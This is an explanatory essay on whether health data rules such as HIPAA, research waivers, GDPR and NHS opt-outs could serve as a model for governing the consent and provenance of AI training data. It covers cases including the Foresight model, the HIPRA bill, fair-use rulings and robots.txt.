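# Health Data Sharing Rules as a Model for Governing AI Training Data

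## The health rules and the AI training corpus

Health data sharing rules are the laws, contracts and technical standards that determine when a hospital, insurer or researcher may use a patient's record for something other than that patient's care. Lawyers call the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for "secondary use". A hospital that reviews old charts to find out why one ward has more infections than the others is making secondary use of them, usually without asking the patients. Developers of AI language models do something comparable on a far larger scale. They train on text that people wrote for other purposes, such as selling a bicycle or remembering a parent, usually without asking the writers. Health systems have had decades to work out when reuse without asking is tolerable, so a number of lawyers, physicians and officials have proposed borrowing their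 terms for AI. Others, including some who used to administer the health rules, think this would do harm.

### Whom the health rules bind

The main American rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which Congress passed in 1996 to help people keep their insurance and to standardize electronic billing. *Why health care privacy is a mess* (2025), an article from IAPP, the professional association for privacy officers, says privacy was "mainly an undefined afterthought". Congress left the details to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose Privacy Rule most health organizations had to follow from April 14, 2003. Rules on security and breach notices came later, and "HIPAA" now commonly means the statute and all these rules together.

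HIPAA's duties fall first on covered entities: health plans, clearinghouses (firms that process billing data) and providers that bill electronically. A covered entity may share patient data with an outside company that works for it. *The HIPAA Privacy Rule at Age 25* (Evans, 2023) gives the examples of a data firm that looks for inefficiencies in a hospital and a law firm that defends a doctor against a malpractice suit. Such a company is a business associate, and so is any subcontractor that handles the data for it. The covered entity must have a contract with the company, called a business associate agreement (BAA), that limits what the company may do. At first, business associates were bound mainly by that contract. Since September 2013, they have also been directly liable to the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of HHS that enforces HIPAA.

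All these organizations must protect protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health information held by an organization that HIPAA covers. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* lists the exceptions, including certain school records, the files a hospital keeps as an employer, and information about anyone dead for more than fifty years. Covered entities may use PHI for treatment, payment and their own operations without asking the patient. In *Stop Trying to Make HIPAA Do a Job It Was Never Built For*, two former federal health-privacy officials, McGraw and Savage (2026), count twelve further categories of use that need no authorization.

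A covered entity can also take data out of HIPAA's reach by de-identifying them, or altering them so that they no longer count as identifying a person. HIPAA recognizes two methods. Under Safe Harbor, the entity removes 18 listed types of identifier and must not know that the remaining data could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of re-identification (linking the data back to a person) is very small.

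Because PHI depends on who holds it, the same fact can be protected in one place and not in another. A blood pressure reading in a clinic's chart is PHI, but a reading that the patient types into a fitness app is not, unless the app's maker works for the clinic. The protection also does not follow a record that the patient moves. In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT* (2026), the law professor Glenn Cohen explains that people who upload their charts to a chatbot are sending them to a company that HIPAA typically does not cover, on terms that the company can change. Other laws do reach such companies. McGraw and Savage point to a Federal Trade Commission rule that treats an app's unauthorized sharing of health data as a breach, and to 23 states with privacy laws that cover health information outside HIPAA, most of which require opt-in consent.

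Research in the United States has its own regulation, the Common Rule. It covers studies that the government conducts or funds, but not those that private companies fund themselves. The rule grew out of the 1979 Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles that a national commission wrote after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1991 and revised it in 2017. Researchers must get informed consent from the people they study unless they use only data that do not identify anyone. Evans summarizes this as "de-identify or get consent". Researchers often share datasets under a data use agreement, a contract that gives a named recipient data for stated purposes and bars the recipient from redistributing them or identifying anyone.

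The scope of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, depends much more on the data than on the holder's profession. The regulation covers information about any identifiable person, so it can apply to a web page as well as a hospital chart. Anyone who processes such data needs a lawful basis. Health data are a special category that needs a further justification, such as explicit consent, public health or scientific research. WIPO's *Health data governance and standards* explains that people also have a right to erasure, with exceptions for legal duties and the public interest, and that truly anonymized data fall outside the law.

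The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, builds on the GDPR. Its first article, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), provides for common rules and infrastructure for using electronic health data both in care (primary use) and for other purposes (secondary use). Approved users must work inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that releases only checked results. Such laws are based on the view that relying on consent is often unworkable. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, notes that asking patients again for each reuse may be impossible when the data come from routine care. It lists Australia, Finland, France, Germany and the United Kingdom among the countries that now allow public-interest reuse without consent, under heightened safeguards.

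### How developers assemble a corpus

A training corpus is all the text and other material from which an AI model learns. Much of the text for frontier models, the most capable of their time, comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying public web pages since 2008. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that its crawler fetched 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The full archive holds over 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), which puts the training sets of language models at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris and colleagues (2026) trace the best-known open corpora, and the web portions of the GPT and Llama training data, to this archive.

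Raw web pages make poor training material, so developers strip out the markup, sort pages by language, remove duplicates and use classifiers to score the rest for quality. They then add other sources, such as computer code, digitized books and scientific papers. Open-1B, a small model whose recipe is fully public, has a training mix of about 450 billion tokens from four existing public datasets, roughly 80% of it from the web. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes three filters. The first kept only the part of one dataset that scored well for educational value, about a quarter of it. The second kept only permissively licensed code files of up to one megabyte, and the third removed empty documents. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that the leading companies usually share the corpus's size, cutoff date or main sources but keep its detailed composition private.

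After this first pass, developers train further on conversations and on examples that people write for training. The corpus therefore comes from four sources, which differ in who could have refused to let the data be used.

Public web pages are those a crawler can fetch without logging in, which excludes much of social media. The developer normally has no contract with the writer. Licensed archives are collections, such as a newspaper's back issues or a forum's posts, that an owner lets the developer use under contract. The owner has agreed to this use, but may not have written the text and is rarely the person it is about.

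The third source is users' conversations with AI products and any files they upload. These can be very intimate. IAPP's *We need to talk about chatbot privacy* describes people using general chatbots as therapists, and warns that personal details are hard to delete when a system stores them as compressed notes on past chats.

The last source is material that developers buy from brokers or commission from paid contributors. Contributors who write sample answers for a fee know what the work is for, but people in a broker's files may not know the files exist. *A Health Privacy Check Up*, from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes companies harvesting data on people's visits to health websites and purchases of over-the-counter medicine, and says such data end up in AI training sets without those people's knowledge.

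### What consent and provenance would require

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, the terms it came under, and what people have done to it since. Consent depends on provenance because nobody can honor a refusal for data they cannot find. To govern either, a developer would have to know whose data are in the corpus and under what terms, and be able to act on a refusal.

Open-1B shows how far even a careful developer is from that. Its developers can name all four datasets they used, and all are permissively licensed. But a license on a collection of web pages does not settle what the writer of any one page agreed to, and a list of datasets does not identify the people discussed in them, such as a man whose divorce somebody described on a blog. If he objects and the maintainers of one dataset remove the page, a near-copy may well remain in another, because Open-1B's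 developers did no deduplication of their own. If he objects after training, the model may also have memorized specific text from the page, and users can sometimes extract memorized text.

### Who wants health rules for AI, and who does not

The simplest proposal is to copy HIPAA. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner calls for "AI's version of HIPAA", a national standard that would protect records of what people type into AI tools. Part of the appeal is surely the name, which most Americans already associate with secrecy.

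Evans offers a more serious case for the HIPAA model, one that does not rest on secrecy. She contrasts the idea of privacy as a person's control over information, exercised by giving or withholding consent, with an older idea that privacy comes from duties on those who handle the information. HIPAA follows the older idea, and Evans thinks that is its strength, because asking people to consent to dealings with an irresponsible company protects them less than putting the company under clear legal duties. She adds that training data that depend on consent tend to leave out the patients whom medical AI already serves worst. She objects, however, that the duties HIPAA imposes in place of consent are too weak. Her argument is also about clinical software that learns from hospital records, and it depends on the duties that doctors and hospitals already have.

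In a 2024 paper, Kristen Greene and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, proposed applying the Belmont principles of research ethics to AI. They had scraped data in mind, since people whose information a developer takes from the web may never have agreed to its use, which would violate the principle of respect for persons. They wanted companies to adopt the principles voluntarily and did not ask for new regulation.

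The health data specialists Rozenblit, Labkoff and Safran argue in *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship* (2026) that the existing frameworks for secondary use are "categorically insufficient" for AI training but are the right foundation to extend. Unlike an ordinary study, which ends in a finding, training produces a model that its owner can sell and deploy for years. They would have the duties continue to apply to the model, starting with a record of its training data.

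The opponents mostly accept the goal but object to using HIPAA to reach it. McGraw and Savage argue that HIPAA exists to let hospitals and insurers share records easily, so extending it to consumer apps would give those apps a dozen permissions that users never expected and might displace stricter state consent laws. McGraw now works for a health company, Citizen Health, and may have an interest in the answer, but the description of HIPAA is accurate. The physician Henry Bair, in *The most honest health conversations* (2026), says "Yes to the principle, no to the mechanism" and wants a rule for consumer health AI. Geoghegan, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond HIPAA*, object that HIPAA protects a narrow category of data well but leaves the rest exposed. They want legislators to limit what any company may collect.

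These critics are all concerned with health information, and their objection applies to some parts of a training corpus more than others. HIPAA's permissions would lower protection where people already have a right to be asked before their data is used, as many do for what they tell a health app. In the United States, people often have no such right over an old public web page, so there the permissions would not take one away.

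### What the health rules take for granted

McGraw and Savage argue that HIPAA's permissions suit a particular setting. The rules assume at least four features of that setting, and it is unclear how many of them each source of training data shares.

The health rules rely on a custodian with duties to the person. A hospital holds a chart because it treated somebody, and it owes that patient confidentiality whatever the patient signed. An AI company that keeps its users' conversations might be in a similar position. It is harder to say who the custodian of a web page would be. The site's owner, Common Crawl and the developer are all candidates, but it is unclear whether any of them owes anything to a person whom the page merely mentions.

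Under health rules, a custodian is also expected to know where the data are going. A business associate agreement (BAA) is made with a particular company, and a data use agreement names its recipient. Rozenblit and colleagues ask who the steward is when a model trained on data from five health systems is used in fifty. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download it, and there is no list of recipients. A rule for training data would have to settle whether it is enough to name those who receive the corpus or whether the rule must also cover those who receive the model.

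HIPAA ties its permissions to uses such as treatment and payment, and research consent usually covers a particular study or field. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, point out that technology used to help limit reuse. Older medical AI needed labeled examples, so recordings of seizures were used to train seizure detectors. A general-purpose model needs no such labels, and its uses are still undecided when it is trained. In their example, researchers release a model trained on clinical brain recordings, and a surveillance firm adapts it to monitor employees' stress. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that even within science, it is unsettled whether consent to one project covers a general model with unforeseen uses. If it does not, a developer would have to list purposes narrow enough to be meaningful but broad enough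 to leave a viable product.

Finally, a medical record concerns one named person, so the patient can ask to see it or object to its use, and the hospital knows which file is meant. A web page has a writer and a host, and may mention a dozen people who don't know they appear in it. Training then breaks up the page. Open-1B's developers joined their documents end to end and cut the result into 4,096-token sequences, so one sequence can contain the end of one person's page and the start of another's. Could anyone trace a person through these sequences, and if not, at what earlier stage would the tracing have to happen?

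## Deciding what may be reused without asking

Tracing people through a corpus matters most when nobody asked them before adding their words. A hospital that wants to reuse a patient's chart without asking must find a permission in the HIPAA rules that covers the use. It can apply some permissions on its own judgment, but others need a board's approval, so it will normally try the easiest first.

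### The permissions in HIPAA

Treatment and payment are the easy cases. A surgeon may send a chart to the patient's physiotherapist, and the billing office may send an insurer what it needs to settle a claim. The permission for health care operations is much wider and covers the work of running a hospital or health plan, including quality improvement, staff training, audits and planning. Its most important boundary is with research. A hospital has to treat a study as research if the study's primary purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge, meaning findings that people elsewhere can use.

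For public health, a covered entity may give PHI to an agency that the law authorizes to collect it, such as a state health department counting measles cases. It may also report a drug's side effects to the manufacturer. No board reviews these disclosures, and the main safeguard is the limit on who may receive them.

Research without the patient's authorization usually needs a waiver. An institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that reviews research on people, can grant one. So can a privacy board, a body that HIPAA allows for this purpose and that must include at least one outsider. Emory University's *Waiver or Alteration of HIPAA* and LSU Law Center's *Standards for Access without Autorization* reproduce the criteria. The board must find that:

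- the use poses no more than minimal risk to people's privacy, because the researchers have an adequate plan to protect the identifiers, an adequate plan to destroy them at the earliest opportunity, and have promised in writing not to reuse the data or pass them on, with narrow exceptions;
- the researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver;
- they could not practicably do it without the PHI.

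A study that also falls under the Common Rule has to pass a similar test under that rule. University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *IRB Approval Criteria Guidance* compares the two tests. The main difference is that the Common Rule considers risk to the research subjects in general, while HIPAA considers risk to their privacy. Both tests suit a project with a protocol and an end. A board can judge a plan to destroy identifiers "at the earliest opportunity" only if it knows roughly when the researchers will finish with them.

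The minimum necessary standard also applies to most of these uses. The covered entity must make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI it uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose requires, so someone has to state the purpose first. A billing clerk may need a procedure code but not the psychiatrist's notes. The standard does not apply when one provider sends records to another for treatment, or when the patient has authorized the use. For research under a waiver, the hospital may rely on the board's description of the data needed.

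### When a hospital or its vendor trains a model

A hospital that trains a model on its own charts to predict which patients will be readmitted, and uses the results on its own wards, is doing quality improvement, which falls under operations. If the same team mainly wants to publish a method for other hospitals, it is doing research and should seek a waiver or the patients' authorization.

The rules for vendors are less clear. A company that records consultations and drafts the doctor's notes is a business associate, and it may use the recordings to provide that service. Using them to improve the product it sells to other hospitals serves the company's own purpose. A business associate generally may not use PHI in ways that the hospital itself could not. HIPAA makes exceptions for the company's own management and administration, and for combining several clients' data to analyze those clients'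 operations. Because the regulation does not mention model training, a vendor can argue that product improvement falls under one of these exceptions. The argument is weakest when the improved product goes to customers who have no connection with the patients.

Without such an exception, the vendor needs the patients' authorization, a waiver, or data that no longer identify anyone. If it pays the hospital for PHI, HIPAA generally treats the deal as a sale, which requires authorization. The classification can also change after training. A hospital might train a readmission model on patient charts for use in its own wards, then license the model to a start-up two years later.

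### How the permissions have performed

In 2009, the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, reviewed HIPAA's effect on research. Its report, *Beyond the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, concluded that the rule protected privacy less well than it should and impeded important research. The committee recommended that Congress take health research out of the Privacy Rule and regulate it separately. For studies using only records, an ethics board would weigh the privacy safeguards, possible harms and public benefit. Congress did not adopt the plan.

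Roberta Ness surveyed about 1,500 epidemiologists for a 2007 paper in JAMA. Roughly two-thirds said the HIPAA Privacy Rule had made research much harder, and only about a quarter thought it had done much for participants' privacy. Their reports of difficulty deserve more weight than their views on privacy, because researchers deal with the rule's burdens directly but rarely see the breaches it prevents.

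Boards also disagree with each other. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) submitted one observational study to 43 Veterans Affairs clinics. Ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky. The study covered ethics review in general, not only HIPAA waivers, but the same kinds of boards decide both. HIPAA does not require boards to report their waivers to HHS, so a national approval rate is hard to establish.

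### Foresight

An English project shows how an exception with a stated purpose can come to be used beyond that purpose. Early in the pandemic, the National Health Service (NHS) began collecting records from general practitioners (GPs) for COVID-19 purposes only. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the UK's data regulator by the campaign group medConfidential, describes the collection as the entire coded GP history of every patient in England who had not opted out of sharing it.

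Emergency pandemic rules were the legal basis for collecting the GP data. The COVID-IMPACT-UK research programme then used the data, together with hospital and other records, under an agreement that lists sixteen universities as the responsible controllers. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national research institute, led the programme. According to medConfidential, HDR UK's own board decided which projects could start.

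One of those projects was Foresight, a model trained to predict the next event in a patient's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people. The records contain more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023. The researchers trained the model in NHS England's secure processing environment, and it has to stay there.

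The researchers announced the project in May 2025. Within weeks, a joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told it about the use of GP data. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted to be sure that data collected for COVID research was not "being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). GPs had a legal stake because each practice is the controller of its patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the regulator. NHS England paused it, and its data protection office began a review.

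The project's defenders made two arguments. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes the model as restricted to COVID-related research, with hopes of widening its scope. An NHS England spokesperson quoted by DESIblitz argued that the GDPR did not apply because the data were anonymised. medConfidential disputes this. NHS England had removed names and NHS numbers but kept each person's events linked under a code, and the regulator's guidance treats such data as personal.

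medConfidential also found no sign that the group representing GPs had reviewed Foresight, although NHS England's stated process required that for GP data. The official minutes fit this account. They list the group's reviews of the wider programme as June 2020 and July 2021, and medConfidential dates the start of Foresight to 2023.

The purpose limit had its clearest test on June 12, 2025, when NHS England asked its Advisory Group for Data whether the programme's last eight pending projects fitted the COVID purpose. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) records that the group supported four and declined to support the other four. (medConfidential said in its complaint that the group refused a majority.) The group supported a study of how patients with atrial fibrillation used health care before and after the pandemic, but not one on unplanned hospital use in the last year of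 life, because it considered the purpose too broad. Members also asked whether any of the projects would use AI, and advised the controllers to find out how people would use any resulting models after the projects ended.

If medConfidential is right that HDR UK's board had already approved all eight, then a board close to the researchers and a more independent one interpreted the same purpose differently in half the cases. The purpose was still narrow enough to give the second board grounds to disagree.

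An NHS England page last edited in July 2025 describes Foresight as paused. The advisory group heard a further update in a confidential session that August. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the researchers have since published a preprint, but that it contains no results checked for release from the secure environment. medConfidential also reports that nobody has submitted the project for approval and that the investigation report does not seem to be public. medConfidential is a party to the dispute, but its account agrees with the minutes on the pause.

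### A bill on how much data AI may use

The Foresight dispute was mainly about the purpose of data use. The U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (S.3097, 2025) addresses the amount of data used. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the bill mainly to protect health information outside HIPAA, such as data from apps and wearables, but the original version also gave HHS a year to publish guidance on how the minimum necessary standard applies to data for AI.

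A Senate committee approved a rewritten version of HIPRA by 22 votes to 0 on July 30, 2026, and reported it on August 4. Under the new text, quoted in Budhraja's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (2026), HHS would have to issue binding regulations within a year of enactment. The regulations would cover health information that developers use to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model, whether or not HIPAA covers it. Budhraja writes for Sahha, a health-data company with an interest in the bill, but Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) describes the same change and adds that HHS would have to review the rules at least every three years. The bill still needs votes in the full Senate and the House.

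HHS would have to decide how much data is the minimum necessary for each purpose. For a model that predicts hospital readmissions, a hospital could measure this by training the model with and without a given field, such as marital status, and dropping the field if the predictions get no worse. That test would set no clear limit for a general-purpose model, because more text of almost any kind makes it better at something. EPIC (2026) told HHS that generative AI had given companies "a nearly infinite appetite for more data". If HHS accepts "building a capable assistant" as a purpose, the minimum could be everything. To avoid that, HHS would have to require narrower purposes or limit the kinds of data, for instance by excluding names.

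The bill might also cover more than apps. As introduced, it defines a regulated entity as anyone who determines the purpose and means of processing identifiable health information, except governments and organizations already under HIPAA. A developer that copies a forum where people discuss their illnesses under their own names seems to fit that definition. The senators probably did not intend this, and HHS could read the definition more narrowly.

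### The exceptions AI developers rely on

For now, developers of general-purpose models mostly justify their use of web text in other ways. In the United States they rely on fair use, a defense to copyright infringement. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

Three trial judges applied this test to AI training in 2025. In February, Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defense for Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions to build a competing legal search tool. In June, William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little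 evidence of harm to their market, and warned that better evidence could defeat the defense in other cases.

Fair use's "amount copied" factor somewhat resembles the "minimum necessary" rule for health data, but both June rulings accepted copying whole books as reasonable for training. The judges also focused on authors' income. Fair use does not protect a person whose secret appears in someone else's book.

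The European Union's 2019 copyright directive makes exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information. For scientific research, research organizations and cultural heritage institutions may mine works they can lawfully access. Anyone else may mine such works for any purpose, unless the rights holder has reserved that right, for example in machine-readable form. Those who use this general exception may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires. A waiver board would recognize this kind of time limit, but no board checks that it is met.

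Personal data in the text need a separate justification under the GDPR, and developers usually claim legitimate interests. The developer must identify a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the rights and interests of the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests could justify AI training, depending on the case. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Legitimate interests is the closest of the developers' justifications to a HIPAA waiver, because both require someone to consider the risk to the people whose data are used. But the developer makes this assessment itself, and a regulator may review it later or not at all.

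### One patient's note and forum post

Suppose a woman with epilepsy tells her neurologist that she stopped her medication during pregnancy and had a seizure while driving. The neurologist writes this in her chart. That evening she posts the same story on a public epilepsy forum, under a username her friends would recognize.

The hospital may pass the note to her obstetrician, because that counts as treatment. It may also use the note in a model that warns its own neurologists about lapsed prescriptions, because that counts as operations. If the doctors suspect that a drug harmed the baby, they may report the suspected harm to the manufacturer. A university that wants to study seizures in pregnancy could ask a board for a waiver, and might well get one, since finding thousands of former patients may be impracticable.

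An AI company might ask for the note to train a general-purpose model, which would be its own product and not part of her treatment. To approve this, a board would need a plan to destroy identifiers and a promise against reuse, but the company wants the model because people can reuse it for anything. A board applying the ordinary criteria would almost certainly refuse, so the company would need her authorization or a de-identified note.

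The same company can collect her forum post without applying to anyone. In the United States, HIPAA does not cover the forum. She owns the copyright in her words, but the company would argue fair use, and her post has hardly any market for training to damage. Copyright does not protect facts, so it gives her no claim over the seizure or the pregnancy.

In the EU, the forum's owner may have opted its pages out of data mining. If not, the company can claim legitimate interests, but it also needs a further legal ground because the post contains health data. It would probably argue that she had manifestly made the information public herself, which the GDPR accepts. That argument fails if her sister wrote the post, and a crawler cannot reliably tell which of them wrote it.

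### An exception for web text

A patient's medical note has two protections that her online post lacks. Before a researcher outside her care can use the note, someone other than the researcher must review the request, and the approval covers a particular purpose. An AI developer that takes the post decides for itself whether to use it, for a product whose uses are not yet settled.

A legislature could let developers train on public web text without asking the writers if an independent board approves the corpus first. The application would describe the sources, explain why each is needed, and list prohibited uses of the model, such as identifying or profiling the people in the text. The board could not read billions of pages, but it could review sources by type and ask for samples. For instance, it could approve encyclopedias and government sites but require the developer either to leave out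 patient forums or to show by experiment how much worse the model performs without them.

The board is easier to transfer to AI training data than the limit on purpose. Green's study of 43 clinics suggests that a single national board would be more consistent than many local ones, and Foresight suggests that its members should not come from the organizations that want the data. For the purpose, "general-purpose AI" would admit every project, and something as narrow as "COVID-19 research" would exclude most products. A list of prohibited uses avoids that choice, but it depends on developers controlling their models after release, which developers of open-weight models cannot do.

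Such an exception would be most useful for public web pages in the United States, where the writers now get no advance review. These pages also fit the waiver criterion on practicability, since a developer cannot contact everyone who has written a web page.

The owner of a licensed archive can limit by contract what the archive is used for. For health information, S.3097 might also give the people who wrote it a say. According to Alston & Bird's summary, the reported bill requires written authorization for any sale or license of the information it covers. A forum might then need patients' permission before licensing their identifiable posts about illness.

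A waiver would be hard to justify for users' conversations. The company collected them to answer questions, and using them to train the next model is its own product development, as it would be for the hospital's transcription vendor. The company can also ask each user through their account, so it can hardly argue that asking is impracticable.

A company needs no exception to use paid contributors' own work, because it can put the terms in their contracts. Brokered data would probably fail the waiver test, which requires a written promise not to pass the data on, because brokers make their money by selling data to others.

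## Asking people and acting on refusals

A hospital needs the patient's permission when no exception covers a use of their data, and some countries let patients object even when an exception applies. Health systems use several forms of permission, which differ most in what happens when someone never answers.

### From a signed form to no choice

Under HIPAA, a patient permits a stated use of their information by signing an authorization. *IRB INSTRUCTIONS HIPAA Authorization in Research Consent Form* (2015), a guide from the American medical college LECOM, lists the form's core elements, which include a specific description of the information, who may release it, who may receive it, each purpose, and a date or event that ends the permission. The form must also tell patients that they can revoke it in writing. Revoking it stops further use but does not undo what the hospital has already done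 in reliance on it.

An auditor can check whether a signed form exists. The Department of Veterans Affairs requires its research sites to do this every year, and Tsan (2025) analyzed the results in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*. Researchers rarely failed to get a required authorization. The failure rate was 0.56% in 2016 and 0.85% in 2024, with a peak of 1.43% in 2021. Tsan attributes the rise to the revised Common Rule, which seems doubtful because the revision did not change HIPAA's forms and the audits had no comparison group.

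An authorization suits a study that is already planned. For later studies, the revised Common Rule added broad consent, which a person gives once for the storage and reuse of identifiable data in unspecified future research. Few institutions seem to want it. BYU's *Exempt Review* excludes the two exemptions that depend on it. The University of Rochester's *Exempt Status Determination* (2024) does the same because federal guidance is lacking, and the University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* cites the "sophisticated tracking system" that broad consent would need. *Broad-scale informed consent* (Chandler, Brady et al., 2019) reports a 2017 survey, conducted before the rule took effect, that asked 61 federally funded research centers about advance consent in a looser sense and found that 24 had no policy work under way.

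These sources do not provide a national count, but the rule itself gives institutions a reason to avoid broad consent. Guidance from a federal advisory committee, published by HHS, notes that no review board can waive consent for someone who has refused broad consent, while a researcher who never asks can still apply for a waiver.

In an opt-out system, silence counts as agreement. Patients have even less say over the uses that HIPAA permits for treatment, payment and operations. They may ask a hospital to restrict these uses, but it can usually decline.

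### Who says yes

The clearest evidence on defaults comes from a randomized trial in South Australia, one of 15 studies reviewed in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023). Berry and colleagues wrote to new mothers about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records to monitor vaccine safety. They told 564 mothers that they would link the records only if the mother agreed, and 565 that they would link them unless she objected. In the opt-in group 21% agreed, while in the opt-out group 95.6% stayed in. Most mothers in both groups never replied, so the default determined whether their children's records could be linked.

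Across the 13 studies that used only opt-in, 84% of people agreed, which makes the loss of participants under opt-in look much smaller. But two large American studies account for about two-thirds of the people in that average. Their staff asked parents at the end of a telephone interview, or patients as they registered at a hospital. Only 57% of people asked by post agreed. AI developers are in a worse position than any of these researchers, because they often have no address for the writer of a web page.

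People who agree also differ from those who don't, so the sample no longer resembles the population, a problem called consent bias. In the Australian trial, mothers with a university education were 3.4 times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16. The opt-out group showed no significant difference by education, although with only 25 objectors the trial could easily have missed one. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry that asked for consent, 13% of the patients who stayed out had metastatic disease, against 3% of those who joined. Some of the missing patients may never have received the form, so part of the bias may come from whom doctors chose to ask. Either way, a survival estimate from that registry would be too optimistic.

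### Opting out in England

England has tried opt-outs on a whole population. In 2014, NHS England was preparing care.data, a plan to copy GP records into a national database. NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices* defines the two objections patients could make. A type 1 objection kept information inside the GP practice, and a type 2 objection stopped the national data body from passing it on. NHS England abandoned the plan in 2016. By December 2017, patients had made about 1.8 million type 1 and 1.4 million type 2 objections, according to *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data*, but the number who had made both is unknown.

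The NHS had more trouble acting on these objections than recording them. In 2015 the national data body admitted that it had not acted on about 700,000 type 2 objections. In 2018 the government disclosed that a software supplier's coding error had kept about 150,000 such objections from reaching the data body.

A national data opt-out replaced the type 2 objection in May 2018. Three years later, the government announced another central collection, General Practice Data for Planning and Research, and gave patients about six weeks to object. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1.34 million new opt-outs in a single month, which raised the opt-out rate from 2.77% to 4.97% of registered patients. The rate doubled among people in their forties. Across areas, it ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear relation to deprivation.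 The government postponed the collection, but few objectors changed their minds. The rate was 5.40% in January 2024 and 5.62% on May 31, 2026.

Tazare and colleagues considered how opt-outs could affect a hypothetical study of 10 million adults with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of people opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did. But people do not opt out at random. If patients with anxiety and patients with the cancer are both more likely to opt out, the remaining data can show a link between the two conditions that does not exist.

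medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) argues that opt-outs have had no such effect, because researchers using the pandemic dataset would have announced any damage loudly. That is a reasonable challenge, but researchers cannot compare their results with records they are not allowed to see. With about 5% of patients missing, the distortion is probably small for common conditions and harder to rule out for rare ones.

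Many people also wrongly believe they have opted out. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,279 adults in which 27% thought they had opted out, about five times the true rate. Another 36% did not know they could.

In a February 2026 reply, reproduced in repetition.me's *Have your say on government e-petitions*, the government said that a recorded opt-out does not apply to the Federated Data Platform, the NHS analysis system that the American company Palantir supplies. Its reason was that the platform's uses support direct care, are legally required or involve anonymised data. Among survey respondents who remembered news about Palantir, 41% said it had made them more likely to opt out, although doing so would not have kept their data off the platform.

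### The opt-out in the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space will give people in the EU a similar right when most of its rules on secondary use start to apply in 2029. Under Article 71, anyone may opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and may reverse the choice later. Secondary use includes training algorithms, so the right covers medical AI.

The opt-out applies only to permits that the authorities issue after the person objects, so a project that already has its permit may go on using the data. A member state may also pass a law that overrides objections, but only for public bodies with health tasks and organizations working for them. The purpose must be something like public health, official statistics or research of important public interest, and the applicant must have no other timely way to get the data. A company building a commercial model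 for itself could not use the override.

### Refusals that machines can read

A website owner can refuse AI crawlers with robots.txt, a text file that names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, and lists the pages it should not fetch. The convention dates from 1994. Newer signals let owners specify which uses they refuse. Content Signals, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that can allow search while refusing AI training. The TDM Reservation Protocol lets a rights holder reserve text and data mining rights under the EU's copyright directive.

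*terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, stresses that robots.txt lets a site state a preference but not enforce it. The EU's AI Act gives such preferences some legal force by requiring developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect machine-readable reservations of rights.

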